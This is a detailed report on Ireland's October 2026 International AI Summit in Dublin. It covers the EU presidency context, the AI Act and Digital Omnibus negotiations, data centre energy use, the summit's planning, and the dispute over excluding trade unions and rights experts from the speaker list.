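# Ireland's International AI Summit in Dublin, October 2026

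## Ireland's EU presidency and the AI policy behind the summit

On 14 October 2026 Ireland hosted the International AI Summit, a one-day, invitation-only conference at the Royal Dublin Society (RDS), a large events venue in Dublin. The Department of Enterprise, Tourism and Employment (the Department) organised it in partnership with the European Commission, the EU's executive. The summit opened European AI Innovation Month, a series of events that ended in Brussels on 17 November. The Irish government launched the Dublin Declaration, a document on "trusted, safe and sovereign AI", at the summit. The theme was "Harnessing AI to Revolutionise Europe's Competitiveness", according to the official event page, the Irish Presidency of the Council of the EU's *International AI Summit*.

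The summit was a conference and had no power to change EU law. In the same months, Ireland was chairing the Council meetings where the law-making took place, and much of the argument about the summit came from that overlap.

### What a Council presidency can do

Ministers from the 27 member states negotiate and adopt EU law in the Council of the EU. Member states take turns chairing the Council for six months each, a role called the Council presidency. Ireland held the presidency for the eighth time from 1 July to 31 December 2026. In its summit announcement, *Ireland’s International AI Summit will officially launch European AI Innovation Month* (2026), the Department of Enterprise, Tourism and Employment described the role as guiding negotiations and brokering agreement between member states.

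The presidency's power is mostly procedural, but not trivial. Officials from the presiding country chair most of the Council's working groups and ministerial meetings. They decide which files come up and when, and they write the compromise texts that the other governments debate. Once the Council and the European Parliament each have a position on a bill, the presidency negotiates for the Council in the "trilogue", the three-way talks with Parliament and the Commission that settle the final wording.

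The presidency cannot propose EU laws, which is the Commission's job, or pass them alone. Most digital legislation needs approval from the Parliament and from a qualified majority in the Council, meaning at least 15 of the 27 states, representing at least 65% of the EU's population. The presidency also does not chair the European Council, where the heads of state or government meet, because that body has its own president.

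Other governments can easily stall the presidency's work, as happened twice in 2026 with data protection reform. Shortly before Ireland took over, the Cypriot presidency hoped that the member states' ambassadors would approve its text, but the item was dropped from the agenda for lack of agreement and the file passed to Ireland, as Il Sole 24 Ore reported in *EU regulations*. In late September, under Irish chairmanship, Germany stopped a vote on the same file, according to Ströbele Romero (2026), in *EU-Staaten entscheiden über Cookie-Banner, KI-Training und Co*.

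### The AI Act in autumn 2026

The AI Act is the EU's main law on artificial intelligence, and it sets duties according to risk. It bans a few practices and places heavy obligations on "high-risk" systems, such as those employers use to sort job applicants. It imposes lighter transparency duties on chatbots and synthetic media, and no duties on most other software. Companies that make general-purpose models, the kind behind ChatGPT, have separate obligations.

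The Act entered into force on 1 August 2024, with its obligations starting in stages. The obligations for high-risk AI systems were due to start on 2 August 2026, but an amending law, Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, came into force six days earlier and postponed them, as Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus delays key deadlines, introduces new rules* explains. The Commission had argued that companies did not yet have the technical standards they would need to comply.

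The amendment did not loosen everything. It added a ban on AI systems that generate nude images of real people without consent, or child sexual abuse material, according to the Council statement that the EEAS, the EU's diplomatic service, published as *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The duty to mark AI-generated content in a machine-readable way also went ahead in August for new systems. Providers of older ones got four more months, as the law firm Lewis Silkin noted in *Council of the EU gives AI Omnibus final green light* (2026). With those changes the timetable looked like this:

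| Date | What starts to apply |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | First bans, for example on social scoring |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties for makers of general-purpose models |
| 2 August 2026 | Marking of AI-generated content, for systems new to the market |
| 2 December 2026 | Marking of AI-generated content, for systems already on the market |
| December 2026 | Ban on AI "nudification" and AI-generated child sexual abuse material |
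| 2 August 2027 | Deadline for each state to set up a "regulatory sandbox", where firms test AI under supervision |
| 2 December 2027 | High-risk rules for stand-alone systems |
| 2 August 2028 | High-risk rules for AI built into products |

When the speakers met in Dublin, the AI Act was in force, but its most demanding part would not apply for more than a year. As chair of the Council, Ireland had little to do with that timing. The Council adopted the amendment on 29 June, two days before the Irish presidency began, and the Cypriot minister Marilena Raouna presented it as an achievement of her country's presidency.

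### Computing power, adoption and sovereignty

The policy behind the summit combined regulation with public money and encouragement. The Commission had set out the money and encouragement in its AI Continent Action Plan of April 2025, on the premise that Europe has researchers and industrial data but too little computing power and too few companies that use AI.

The plan has two tiers of computing centres. An AI factory is built around one of the EU's publicly funded supercomputers, and start-ups and researchers can train models and get technical help there. An AI gigafactory is much larger, with around 100,000 advanced AI chips, and is meant for training the biggest models. The Commission wanted up to five gigafactories and announced a €20 billion fund to draw in private investors, but the programme was running late by the time of the summit.

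The Apply AI strategy followed in October 2025 and covers the use of AI. It directs about €1 billion from existing EU programmes towards AI adoption in sectors such as healthcare, manufacturing and energy, and in public administration. It also encourages organisations to consider AI first when solving problems. The Apply AI Summit, which closed European AI Innovation Month, was named after the strategy. The Dublin programme similarly had one strand on applied AI and another on building Europe's AI capacity.

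A theme throughout is digital sovereignty, Europe's ability to make its own decisions about the digital infrastructure, data and technology it depends on. How far this should go is disputed. One version would have European governments favour European suppliers to rely less on American cloud and AI companies, but Ireland prefers a milder one. Niamh Smyth, the Irish minister of state for AI, said when signing a joint declaration on the subject in Berlin in November 2025 that Europe must pursue sovereignty "in an open manner". According to the Department of Enterprise, Tourism and Employment's *Ireland signs Declaration for European Digital Sovereignty*, sovereignty should also leave room for "trusted partners who have been part of our success for decades", a description that, for Ireland, fits American technology companies very well.

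### The Digital Omnibus

"Omnibus" is EU jargon for a package that amends many laws at once. The Commission presented the Digital Omnibus in November 2025. RTÉ, the Irish public broadcaster, reported at the time that its stated aims were to lighten the regulatory burden, help European AI start-ups and make Europe more competitive in a market that American and Chinese firms dominate. The promised saving was €5 billion by 2029 (Rijo, 2026, *Explaining Digital Omnibus*). Supporters call the package simplification, while digital rights campaigners called it the biggest rollback of data protection in the EU's history.

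The package contained two bills, which coverage of the summit sometimes confused. The first, the AI Act amendment described above, had already been adopted. According to Digital Policy Alert's *Council of the European Union adopted Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation*, the Commission proposed it on 19 November 2025, Parliament and Council reached a provisional deal on 7 May 2026, and Parliament adopted it on 16 June, followed by the Council on 29 June. The second bill, often called the data omnibus, was still unfinished in October, and Ireland was chairing the work on it. It covers five subjects.

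The first is the definition of personal data in the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law. The Commission wanted data to count as personal only for an organisation that can actually identify the people in it. For example, a hospital might replace patients' names with codes, keep the key and send the records to a software company. Under the Commission's wording, the records would still be personal data at the hospital but might not be at the company, in which case the GDPR would no longer apply to them there. Member states opposed the change from early in the year. By March, a Council compromise had removed several of the proposals that privacy groups feared most. EDRi, a network of digital rights organisations, welcomed this in *The Digital Omnibus* (2026) but still asked for the whole bill to be rejected. Ströbele Romero reported that under the Irish draft of 2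 October, coded data could still count as non-personal for certain recipients, with extra safeguards.

AI training was the most contested subject by October. The GDPR requires a legal ground for any use of personal data, such as consent or "legitimate interest". Under legitimate interest, a company doesn't need to ask permission but must weigh its own interest against the rights of the people concerned. AI developers already rely on this ground, and regulators judge the results case by case. The new clause would write it into the law specifically for AI, provided the company meets certain standards. Defenders say the clause clarifies existing law, while noyb, an Austrian privacy group, considers it a blanket permission.

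Governments also disagreed over the three remaining subjects, which drew less public attention. The bill would cut back cookie consent banners, but in June, 13 member states wanted this handled separately from the package. It would create a single EU portal for reporting cyberattacks, which several states rejected as complex and a security risk in itself. It would also rework the laws on data sharing, where Germany, France and others wanted stronger protection for trade secrets. These positions come from Agence Europe's *Trade secrets, rules on cookies and reporting of cyber incidents*.

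Ireland's own role came into question over the AI-training clause. Member states had removed the clause from the main text in June, but on 21 September noyb obtained a leaked Irish draft that restored it. Critics said the new version went further than the Commission's original. The Brussels Times' *Leaked AI proposal, open letter, Google drinks* (2026) quotes Bram Vranken of Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that monitors lobbying. He concluded that Ireland could not be an "honest broker", the neutral mediator that a presidency is customarily expected to be. In July, more than 50 academics had already asked Ireland in an open letter to step aside from digital and tax files. A spokesperson for the presidency answered that it was seeking agreement "while fully upholding data privacy and fundamental rights", and declined to comment on the honest-broker charge. Barry Colfer, research director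 at a Dublin institute for European affairs, thought that Irish officials took the role seriously and that Ireland's view on digital rules was not at all unusual in the EU.

The leaked draft is weaker evidence than Vranken suggests. A presidency writes what it thinks a majority will accept, and Germany and other large states informally backed the clause. Poland, Czechia, Sweden and Denmark were also pressing for further changes to the bill, while Spain, Bulgaria, Latvia and Estonia objected to the AI clause. The latest compromise also moved towards the opponents' position by giving people a right to object to the use of their data for AI training. The suspicion still had some basis, because Ireland chose to revive a clause the member states had set aside.

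A week before the summit, the member states had no common position. Their ambassadors were due to discuss the Irish draft on 7 October, and agreement came on 21 October, the date of the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026). Parliament was further behind. Its two lead negotiators, the social democrat Marina Kaljurand and the conservative Aura Salla, were working through more than 1,500 amendments and disagreed on the basic aim. Kaljurand ruled out compromises on data protection, while Salla wanted "a real deregulation agenda". They expected Parliament to have a position in February 2027, and the trilogue cannot start before then. By that time, the presidency would have passed to Lithuania. *At Ireland’s AI Summit, Tech Industry Dominates as Civil Society Sits Out* (Carolan, 2026) describes Ireland as chairing the "final stages" of the Omnibus, but this is true only of the talks inside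 the Council.

### Ireland's dependence on US technology firms

The suspicion about Irish neutrality stems from the technology sector's role in the Irish economy. Sixteen of the world's 20 largest technology companies have operations in Ireland, and the sector employs more than 100,000 people there, according to figures from the state's investment agency cited by The Brussels Times. Google and Meta run their European business from Dublin. Such arrangements make Ireland's Data Protection Commission the lead enforcer of the GDPR for the EU against many of these companies.

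Carolan wrote that Microsoft and Apple paid about 40% of Ireland's corporation tax "last year", which would be 2025. The figure comes from an estimate for 2024 by Cronin (2026), in *More concentration, more risk*, an analysis for the Irish Fiscal Advisory Council, the state's budget watchdog. Cronin estimated that two technology groups paid almost €11 billion, or almost 40% of receipts, and that a third group, in pharmaceuticals, brought the share to 46%. Cronin did not name the groups and called the estimates "much cruder than we would like", because companies do not publish the accounts that would confirm them. RTÉ reported that the three were understood to be Apple, Microsoft and Eli Lilly.

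The official totals are consistent with this. Ireland collected €28.1 billion in corporation tax in 2024, excluding one-off back taxes from an EU court ruling, according to *Corporation Tax* (2026) from Revenue, the tax authority. Eleven billion is 39% of that. In 2025 receipts rose to €32.9 billion, nearly a third of all Irish tax, and foreign multinationals paid 87% of it. The share paid by the ten largest corporate groups held steady at 59%, so the top two plausibly paid close to 40% in 2025 as well, but Cronin's figure does not cover that year. Corporation tax from two companies appears to supply more than a tenth of all Irish tax revenue.

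Cronin's list of things that could shrink this income includes unsuccessful products, changes in US tax and trade policy, disappointing returns on AI investment and "tighter regulation of the industry". The last is awkward for Ireland because it chairs negotiations on that regulation. The outcome could directly affect the Irish budget on a scale few other member states face, though this does not show that Irish officials bend the rules to protect revenue.

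The government treated these companies' presence as a reason for Ireland to host the summit. Peter Burke, the enterprise minister, said the summit would attract further investment, and Smyth called Ireland "the bridge between Europe and the global tech sector". Both also spoke of responsible AI. Burke wanted more small and medium-sized firms to adopt AI, and Smyth wanted to show off Irish-grown businesses beside the multinationals.

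### Data centres

The same industry has made Ireland an extreme case in the debate over how much electricity computing should use. Data centres used 23% of the country's metered electricity in 2025, up from 5% in 2015, according to the Central Statistics Office (CSO). All Irish homes used 28%. Data centres' consumption grew by 10% in one year, to 7,663 gigawatt hours, while consumption by all other customers grew by 2%. Over the decade, data centres accounted for about three quarters of the growth in Irish electricity demand.

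Forecasts show data centres' electricity demand rising further, though they measure different things. The energy regulator, the CRU, cites a projection of 31% of national demand by 2034, which counts only data centres that already hold grid contracts. Two weeks before the summit, an Oireachtas (parliamentary) committee heard a figure of about 35% by 2035, according to The Irish Times' *New data centres designed for AI* (2026). In June, Hannah Daly, an energy researcher at University College Cork, presented the committee with a figure of 5.8 gigawatts of additional demand by 2040, roughly equal to the country's highest recorded peak. She cautioned that the figure came from consulting interested parties and is not a demand forecast, according to The Irish Times' *Data centre electricity demand could exceed power usage of entire country* (2026).

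The regulator, the CRU, had restricted this growth since 2021. *CRU publishes long awaited final policy on data centre connections*, by the law firm William Fry, describes the 2021 rules as so strict that they were in practice a moratorium on new connections. In December 2025 the CRU allowed new connections again, with conditions. A new data centre must have generators or batteries on site or nearby that can match its maximum demand. Within six years, it must also cover at least 80% of its yearly consumption with new Irish renewable power.

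The remaining 20%, and potentially far more in the first six years, can come from fossil fuels, which Daly argued would raise emissions and breach Irish climate law. Friends of the Earth asked for a freeze on building, as The Irish Times reported in *Data centre expansion ‘a runaway train taking Ireland away from climate targets’* (2026). When a United Nations report called Ireland a "cautionary tale" in June, the energy minister, Darragh O'Brien, replied that the government was managing the demand appropriately. An industry lobbyist made the opposite complaint in The Irish Times' *Data centre policies risk decline in tech industry* (2026) the week after the summit, blaming slow grid connections for driving investors away.

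By November the connection rules were before the High Court. The regulator's lawyers denied that it had breached climate law and argued that its primary role was to protect the security of the electricity supply, according to The Irish Times' *Utilities regulator denies that it breached climate legislation with data centre framework* (2026).

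## Planning the summit, March to September 2026

The idea of an Irish AI summit predates the March 2026 announcement. In July 2025 IrishCentral reported that Niamh Smyth, the minister of state for AI, was about to put a summit proposal to the Oireachtas committee on AI. The outlet expected the proposal to centre on ethical guardrails for AI development, and expected the committee's chair, Malcolm Byrne, to ask whether the event would showcase Ireland's "ethical, transparent, and trustworthy governance model". Because the article previewed a pitch, it is weak evidence of the government's intentions. But it describes a summit about governing AI, while the government's documents from February 2026 onwards put the economy first.

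### The commitment in the national strategy

The government committed to the summit in its national digital and AI strategy, the Department of the Taoiseach's *Digital Ireland*. Number 34 of the strategy's 90 deliverables is to host an "International AI and Digital Summit" in October 2026 "to showcase Ireland as a digital and regulatory hub". The Department of Enterprise, Tourism and Employment has the lead. The Department of the Taoiseach's *Executive Summary* (2026), published on 18 February, gives a second purpose, to advance "a responsible and competitive AI ecosystem in Europe".

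The summit appears in "Grow", the part of the strategy that deals with business, rather than in "Lead", which deals with regulation. It comes under the objective of making Ireland more attractive to global technology companies, next to a plan for attracting very energy-intensive industry. On paper, the summit began at least partly as a way of promoting investment, which makes the later choice of speakers less surprising.

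### The March announcement

By 5 March, when RTÉ reported the announcement, the summit's title no longer included the word "Digital". The theme was "Enabling AI to Power European Growth". The Department of Enterprise, Tourism and Employment promised over a thousand participants, including heads of government, chief executives, investors and academics. It named one keynote speaker, Henna Virkkunen, the European Commission's executive vice-president for technological sovereignty, security and democracy.

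Smyth had recently attended the AI Impact Summit in New Delhi and concluded from it that rapid progress had to go together with trust and accountability. She wanted the one-day Dublin conference "to move beyond dialogue into decisive, global leadership".

### A new theme in April

The first theme lasted about six weeks. In April the Department's *Harnessing AI* presented the summit under its final title, "Harnessing AI to Revolutionise Europe's Competitiveness". The Department gave no reason for the change, but the most likely explanation is that competitiveness was a slogan of the whole Irish presidency. Peter Burke, the enterprise minister, called it "an important theme for the Irish Presidency" in June. The Department's July priorities for its part of the presidency included a European Competitiveness Fund and a lighter regulatory burden.

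The April release also gave the first substantial details of the summit. It named the RDS as the venue, announced an exhibition and made "applied AI" the focus, meaning the use of AI in companies and public services rather than research on it. The Department now described the participants as EU commissioners and ministers, senior executives of major companies and "globally recognised AI experts". This description omitted heads of government and academics, but the Government of Ireland's event page, *International AI Summit 2026*, included both again by May.

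On the summit's website, the Irish Presidency of the Council of the EU divided the subject into three strategic themes:

- **Applied AI & Sectoral Value Creation** covered the use of AI in healthcare, life sciences, financial services, manufacturing, agriculture and public services.
- **Infrastructure – Building Europe's AI Capacity** covered computing power, semiconductors, quantum technologies, digital connectivity and sustainable energy.
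- **The AI Opportunity Ahead** covered agentic AI (systems that carry out tasks of many steps with little supervision), quantum-enabled systems and "workforce transformation".

The organisers also planned three cross-cutting strands: collaboration, talent and skills, and "trustworthy AI governance as a competitiveness advantage". In the last of these, they presented governance as something that helps European companies compete. The outline had no obvious place for discussing whether rules should also keep companies from using AI in some ways.

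Trustworthy AI had been more prominent in May, when the Government of Ireland listed it as a separate panel subject alongside competitiveness, digital infrastructure, investment and skills, and promised panels with "academic experts". The event page of the Irish Presidency of the Council of the EU is probably later, since it links to the finished website. It lists the three strategic themes as the panel subjects and "policymakers and industry leaders" as the panellists. Carolan found no academics among the speakers in the final programme. The trade unions and IHREC, the state's human rights body, were meanwhile asking for workers and rights to be included in the programme. IHREC sent *Human rights and Equality Considerations in the International AI Summit 2026 Programme* (2026) to the Department on 15 June, when a first letter from April was still unanswered.

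### Who helped to plan it

The best record of the preparations is the minutes of a meeting on 15 April, the Department's *Enterprise Digital Advisory Forum 15 April 2026* (2026). At the forum, officials and businesses discuss digital policy. Google, IBM, Meta, Microsoft, Stripe and Johnson & Johnson attended, as did the employers' group Ibec and several organisations for start-ups and smaller firms. No trade union was on the attendance list.

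Michelle Kearney, an official in the Department, told the forum that Smyth and her officials were deciding on the themes and speakers with "key stakeholders", including IDA Ireland, the state agency that works to attract foreign investors, and Enterprise Ireland, which supports Irish-owned companies. The forum's members offered to help, and the organisers agreed to contact them if help was needed.

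All six of the large companies at that meeting later had speakers on the programme, but this is weak evidence that the meeting got them their places. The minutes record a briefing and an offer of help but no request for speaking slots, and companies of this size would have been on almost any list for a summit on applied AI in Ireland. IDA Ireland's role seems to have shaped the event more, since an agency whose job is to win foreign investment was working on choosing the speakers.

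Officials also said at the meeting that the Department was preparing a strategy to speed up the use of AI by established firms of every size in selected sectors. It intended to finish the strategy during the presidency and launch it at the summit. *Digital Ireland* had already set a deadline of the last quarter of 2026 and called for "ambitious sectoral targets and milestones".

### Speakers, exhibitors and numbers

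On 4 June the Department named its first group of speakers. The Department's *First look at speakers for International AI Summit 2026* listed Virkkunen and four company executives:

- Cristiano Amon, chief executive of the American chip company Qualcomm
- Robert Gentz, co-founder and joint chief executive of the German online fashion retailer Zalando
- Eileen O'Mara, chief revenue officer of the payments company Stripe
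- Edmond Scanlon, chief executive of the Irish food company Kerry Group

The Taoiseach, Burke and Smyth were to welcome attendees. By September the Irish Presidency of the Council of the EU had listed 24 speakers on the summit's website, besides these three hosts. Two were EU commissioners and 22 came from companies. More names were to follow.

Registration for the exhibition, the Innovation Spotlight, opened with the June announcement. Start-ups, small and medium-sized firms and multinationals could apply through a form on the website to show their AI products to policymakers, investors and the media. Smyth urged Irish businesses in particular to apply. People who simply wanted to attend had no way to put themselves forward.

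Expected attendance also rose in June, from over a thousand to 1,500, and the Department did not explain the increase. It said the delegates would include chief executives, investors, multinationals, public sector leaders and media. It again did not mention academics and heads of government, whom the March announcement had included.

The detailed programme took longer than the organisers had suggested. In April Kearney told the forum to expect it "shortly". On 19 August, eight weeks before the summit, the business group Dublin Chamber was still telling its members in *Ireland to launch European AI Innovation Month in Dublin* (2026) that programme details would come in the following weeks.

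### Invitations and accreditation

The Department's early notice, *International AI Summit 2026*, said that official invitations and "registration for tickets" would follow, which left it unclear whether some places would be open to the public. The website later stated, "Delegate attendance is by invitation only."

The public correspondence register of Estonia's Ministry of Economic Affairs and Communications shows how the system worked for governments. On 21 July the ministry logged a letter from Burke and Smyth, listed under the Department of Enterprise, Tourism and Employment (2026). The letter opens "Dear Minister", without a name, so the same text presumably went to other governments.

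An electronic invitation would follow the letter within days, and the minister would use it to confirm attendance. Everyone attending then had to be accredited before the summit, because it was "a high-security event". A minister who planned to bring officials or advisers had to send the organisers their names and email addresses for security clearance. The minister could also appoint an "Accreditation Officer" to handle these steps for the delegation.

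Security is a good reason to require accreditation at an event attended by commissioners and ministers. It is a weaker reason to make the event invitation-only, since organisers can vet applicants just as they vet people they have picked. Burke and Smyth did not explain in the letter how the Department chose its guests. Carolan reported that the guest list was still not public five days before the summit, so outsiders could count the speakers but could not check who was in the audience.

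### What the government wanted to achieve

The government set out its aims across the strategy, the press releases, the April minutes and the letter to ministers, but never in a single list. Many are too vague to test as written. The table lists the main aims and the kind of evidence relevant to each.

| Stated aim | When, and by whom | Evidence to look for |
|---|---|---|
| Showcase Ireland as a digital and regulatory hub | February, national strategy | Regulators on the programme as well as companies |
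| Attract further investment | March, Burke | Investments that companies connect with the summit |
| Highlight Ireland's commitment to responsible AI, safety and skills | March, Burke | Time on the programme for these subjects |
| Shape the European agenda on AI "at the highest level" | March, Smyth | Later EU decisions that draw on the summit |
| Leave a lasting legacy for Ireland as a technology location | March and April, Smyth | Follow-up work with money or staff behind it |
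| Launch the sectoral AI strategy | April, officials | Publication at the summit |
| Give Irish start-ups and smaller firms a platform | June, Smyth | Their presence in the exhibition and on stage |
| Set out Europe's path to leadership in "human-centric and trustworthy AI" | June, the Department | A text with specific steps and support from other governments |
| Bring 1,500 delegates to Dublin | June, the Department | An attendance figure |
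| Examine opportunities for international collaboration | July, Burke and Smyth | Agreements or joint projects with other countries |

Attendance is the only one of these aims with a figure. The government did not say how much investment it hoped for, how many more firms should adopt AI, or by when. Only the launch of the sectoral strategy can be checked with a simple yes or no.

The summit's broadest aim, to strengthen Europe's position in AI, was also the least clearly defined. The Irish Presidency of the Council of the EU wanted the summit to "reinforce Europe's position as a global leader in applied artificial intelligence", which implies that Europe was already a leader. In July the Department wanted to "position Europe at the forefront", which suggests that it was not there yet. The second version is more realistic, given the American and Chinese lead, but one conference could hardly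 change Europe's position measurably.

In their July letter to ministers, Burke and Smyth added a motive that had been less prominent in the earlier publicity. They wrote that the presidency came at a pivotal moment for Europe's "technological sovereignty", competitiveness and capacity to innovate. "Sovereign" later became one of the three adjectives in the subtitle of the Dublin Declaration, which none of the announcements from March to August had mentioned.

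### The cost

The government disclosed part of the cost on 29 September, two weeks before the summit. In answer to parliamentary question 350, from Sinéad Gibney, a Social Democrats TD (member of parliament), it said €341,000 was coming from the presidency budget. Two state agencies were also contributing, but the answer did not include the amounts. The agencies were presumably IDA Ireland and Enterprise Ireland, which had worked on the programme.

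€341,000 comes to about €227 for each of the 1,500 delegates. The full cost to the public also included whatever the agencies paid.

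## The dispute over who would speak, April to October 2026

On 17 April, the Irish Human Rights and Equality Commission (IHREC) wrote to the Department about the programme. Officials had briefed companies about the summit two days earlier at the Enterprise Digital Advisory Forum. The Department was still choosing themes and speakers, so it had plenty of time to act on the letter. Trade unions and members of the Oireachtas later also pressed for changes. By October the organisers had added one trade unionist, who was to share a ten-minute slot.

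### IHREC's two letters

IHREC is an independent state body with a formal role under the AI Act, so the Department was hearing from an authority with legal powers rather than from a campaign group. Article 77 lets designated national authorities that need to protect fundamental rights obtain the documentation companies must keep on high-risk systems. For example, IHREC could ask for the records of a recruitment tool that seemed to discriminate against women.

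Deirdre Malone, IHREC's director, addressed the letter to Jean Carberry, an assistant secretary in the Department. In IHREC's *Letter to the Department of Enterprise, Tourism and Employment* (2026), Malone welcomed the summit and wrote that Ireland had "a vital opportunity to lead Europe's adoption and progressive use of AI", provided that innovation and competitiveness did not come at the expense of transparency, accountability and rights. She wanted the programme to include a discussion of the value of effective AI regulation, with reference to fundamental rights. She also wanted experts in human rights and equality among the speakers, panellists and participants, and offered to suggest names.

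Malone relied heavily on commitments that the Irish government and the European Commission had already made. The Commission's 2019 ethics guidelines include human oversight, privacy, non-discrimination and accountability in their definition of trustworthy AI, as well as technical reliability. At the UN Human Rights Council in 2025, Ireland had called for AI governance guided by human rights frameworks, and its national digital strategy promised to protect citizens' fundamental rights. Malone presented the summit as a chance to show that commitment in practice.

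IHREC's chief commissioner, Liam Herrick, had also recently written to Niamh Smyth, the minister of state for AI. He proposed a meeting to discuss the summit, IHREC's role under the AI Act and the government's outline of a bill on AI regulation.

Malone wrote to Carberry again on 15 June, having received no answer in two months. She understood that the Department had not engaged more widely on the issue either. By then the Department had named the first speakers and launched the summit's website. IHREC welcomed the references to trustworthy AI and governance in this material but found nothing about fundamental rights. Malone asked what the Department was doing to include them.

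Neither IHREC nor the Department appears to have published a reply to the second letter, though officials may have answered privately. The final agenda had no speaker from IHREC and no independent expert on rights. The closest to either was Michael McGrath, the EU commissioner for democracy, justice, the rule of law and consumer protection. He could explain the Commission's policy on rights, but he belonged to the body that had proposed the Digital Omnibus, and Malone had asked for specialists in human rights and equality.

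### The unions' campaign

On 16 July, the Financial Services Union (2026), which represents staff in banking and finance, called on the government to invite trade unions to contribute. Its general secretary, John O'Connell, complained of "another day and another announcement" about leading technology figures who would attend.

O'Connell also paraphrased Smyth as saying that people from government, industry and research would take part in panels and discuss the future of AI in the workplace. Smyth's own words may have been less restrictive, but as O'Connell reported them, the discussion would include representatives of employers and not of employees.

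O'Connell argued partly from fairness, because employees would bear the effects of AI and some could lose their jobs. He also cited his union's experience. It takes part in EU-level talks between banks and unions, where the two sides had agreed principles on AI. It had also negotiated an agreement with Bank of Ireland on how AI affects the workplace, and had published research with TASC, an Irish think tank. The union's experience was the stronger argument for a place on the programme, because the summit was about applied AI and the union knew first-hand how a large company applies it when staff have some say.

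Other unions made the same complaint in July. On 4 September the Communications Workers' Union (CWU) told its members that the summit "does not include any worker representatives". The notice, CWU's *GSG 26-26 Workers’ AI Counter Summit* (2026), invited them to a rival event that the union's technology workers' branch was organising for the weekend before the summit. The union wrote that it did not oppose technology or its use at work, but it objected to leaving the decisions to politicians and technology companies alone. It wanted to discuss what part collective bargaining, the negotiation of working conditions between unions and employers, should play.

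Unions had similar complaints about other Irish AI policy. Kevin Callinan, the general secretary of the public-service union Fórsa, pointed to the AI strategy of the HSE, which runs the public health service. None of the thirty organisations that contributed to the strategy represented workers, according to The Irish Times' *Workers as well as employers need to feel AI benefit* (2026). Like the CWU, Callinan said that Fórsa did not oppose AI outright.

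### The committee hearing

Smyth proposed a summit to the Oireachtas committee on AI in July 2025. She told members that the EU presidency was an opportunity to present Ireland as a global leader in AI, and referred to the AI Action Summit that France had hosted in Paris that February. RTÉ noted that academics had attended the Paris summit alongside world leaders and chief executives.

Some committee members were already uneasy about Smyth's priorities. TDs asked her that month whether the government was committed to regulating AI, and the Social Democrats TD Sinéad Gibney challenged her focus on business. Smyth accepted that Ireland would lose jobs to AI but could not yet say how many, according to The Journal's *Minister says Irish jobs will be lost to AI*.

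In 2026 Gibney demanded that the enterprise minister, Peter Burke, meet the committee as well, to discuss what regulation could prevent mass unemployment. In the Social Democrats' *Government has no plan for unemployment caused by rise of AI*, she gave the example of Meta, which planned to lay off 10% of its employees while reporting a record quarterly profit of $26 billion. Meta had 1,800 staff in Ireland, 40% fewer than three years earlier. The company later took part in the summit's panels.

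The hearing that may have changed the programme came later, probably in September. Carolan (2026) reported in *Riverdance Inside, Protestors Outside at Ireland’s Big AI Branding Bash* that members of the Oireachtas challenged "the minister in charge" over the lack of worker representation. She did not name the minister or the committee, give a date, or report the minister's answer, so her account is hard to match with the parliamentary record. The hearing was most likely held by the AI committee, because Carolan called Gibney a "committee member" and Gibney sits on that committee. The minister was probably Smyth, who was responsible for AI, but could have been Burke, whose department organised the summit and whom Gibney had been trying to get to attend.

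### A shared slot for the CWU

The organisers gave a CWU representative part of a ten-minute session called "The Changing World of Work". The union would share it with Technology Ireland, which Ibec's *Technology Ireland statement on the formation of a Joint Oireachtas Committee* (2025) describes as the technology sector's association within Ibec, the employers' group. An even split would leave the union five minutes in a full-day programme. Ibec had also been close to the preparations for much longer, having attended the April forum.

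The CWU was an odd choice in one respect, because one of its branches was organising the counter-summit. The Department does not appear to have explained the decision. One plausible reason is that the CWU has members in the technology industry, which makes it a natural counterpart to Technology Ireland.

There are three accounts of what prompted the addition. On 9 October Carolan wrote that the unions had criticised the summit in July and that the organisers "subsequently" added the CWU. On 14 October she reported that the addition had followed the committee hearing. The Financial Services Union gave the third account on 13 October, in *FSU will attend the EU AI Conference after securing union participation*, saying that it had criticised the lack of union involvement in September and afterwards lobbied the government and met Smyth.

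The dates show that the first account is incomplete. On 10 September, eight weeks after the Financial Services Union's first call, the summit's website still listed only the three government hosts, commissioners and company executives. Carolan described the shared slot on 9 October. The organisers therefore seem to have made the change during those four weeks, while the unions were renewing their criticism and, by Carolan's account, Oireachtas members were taking it up.

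The hearing looks like the most likely trigger of the three, since a minister had to answer the complaint in front of elected members, but the evidence for it is thin. Carolan did not say where she learned of the connection, and wrote only that the addition "came after" the challenge. The Financial Services Union did not say whether it met Smyth before or after the CWU got its slot. The Financial Services Union's lobbying and the hearing could easily have both contributed, because the union's public complaints gave TDs something specific to ask about.

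The organisers might also have been planning to include a union all along. The Irish Presidency of the Council of the EU had promised on the website that more speakers would follow. But O'Connell said the government had "planned to proceed" without the voice of employees, and that unions should not have to lobby for an invitation.

O'Connell's own union got a delegate place but no speaking slot, and the only union speaker would come from the CWU. He said his union would argue that employers should not decide alone how to bring AI into the workplace, and that any such change should go through collective bargaining.

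### The arguments over the speaker list

The critics thought the programme left out the people AI affects and those who study it. John Bohan, a CWU organiser of the counter-summit, told Carolan that debates about AI were "massively one-sided in favor of corporate interests". Companies that sell or use AI can describe its benefits well but have less reason to dwell on job losses or discriminatory decisions. The counter-summit's organisers also accused the government of pandering to technology giants in its industrial policy. IHREC made a milder argument, accepting the aim of wider AI adoption but wanting rights to be part of the discussion.

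The government does not seem to have answered these criticisms point by point before the summit, but its statements suggest a defence. The summit was meant to get more European businesses to use AI, and executives may learn from others who have already introduced it in a food company or an online shop. The government also hoped to attract investment, which companies control. A speaker list drawn from business is quite normal for such an event.

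Two further points favour the government. The summit was only the opening event of European AI Innovation Month, which the Department of Enterprise, Tourism and Employment described as covering "political vision, research excellence, and industrial uptake" over four weeks, so researchers could in principle speak at another event. The critics were also missing out on publicity and access to commissioners and ministers, but not on a vote, because the summit could not adopt laws.

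This defence is unconvincing because the organisers had promised more than a trade conference. The official outline included "workforce transformation" and "trustworthy AI governance", and it is hard to justify discussing the first without workers' representatives or the second without anyone from a rights body. In May the government had also promised panels with "academic experts", so critics who wanted academics included were mostly asking the organisers to keep that promise.

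Business adoption also depends on employees more than the government allowed for in its argument. A bank can buy an AI system without asking its staff, but they have to work with it, and they may resist if they expect to lose their jobs because of it. The Bank of Ireland agreement was an example of how a company and a union had dealt with this, so a session on it would have suited the government's own theme.

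The critics have a weaker case about who was excluded from the event altogether. The organisers had not published the guest list, and academics could have been in the audience even though none were on stage. The Financial Services Union's late invitation shows that the guest list and the speaker list were different.

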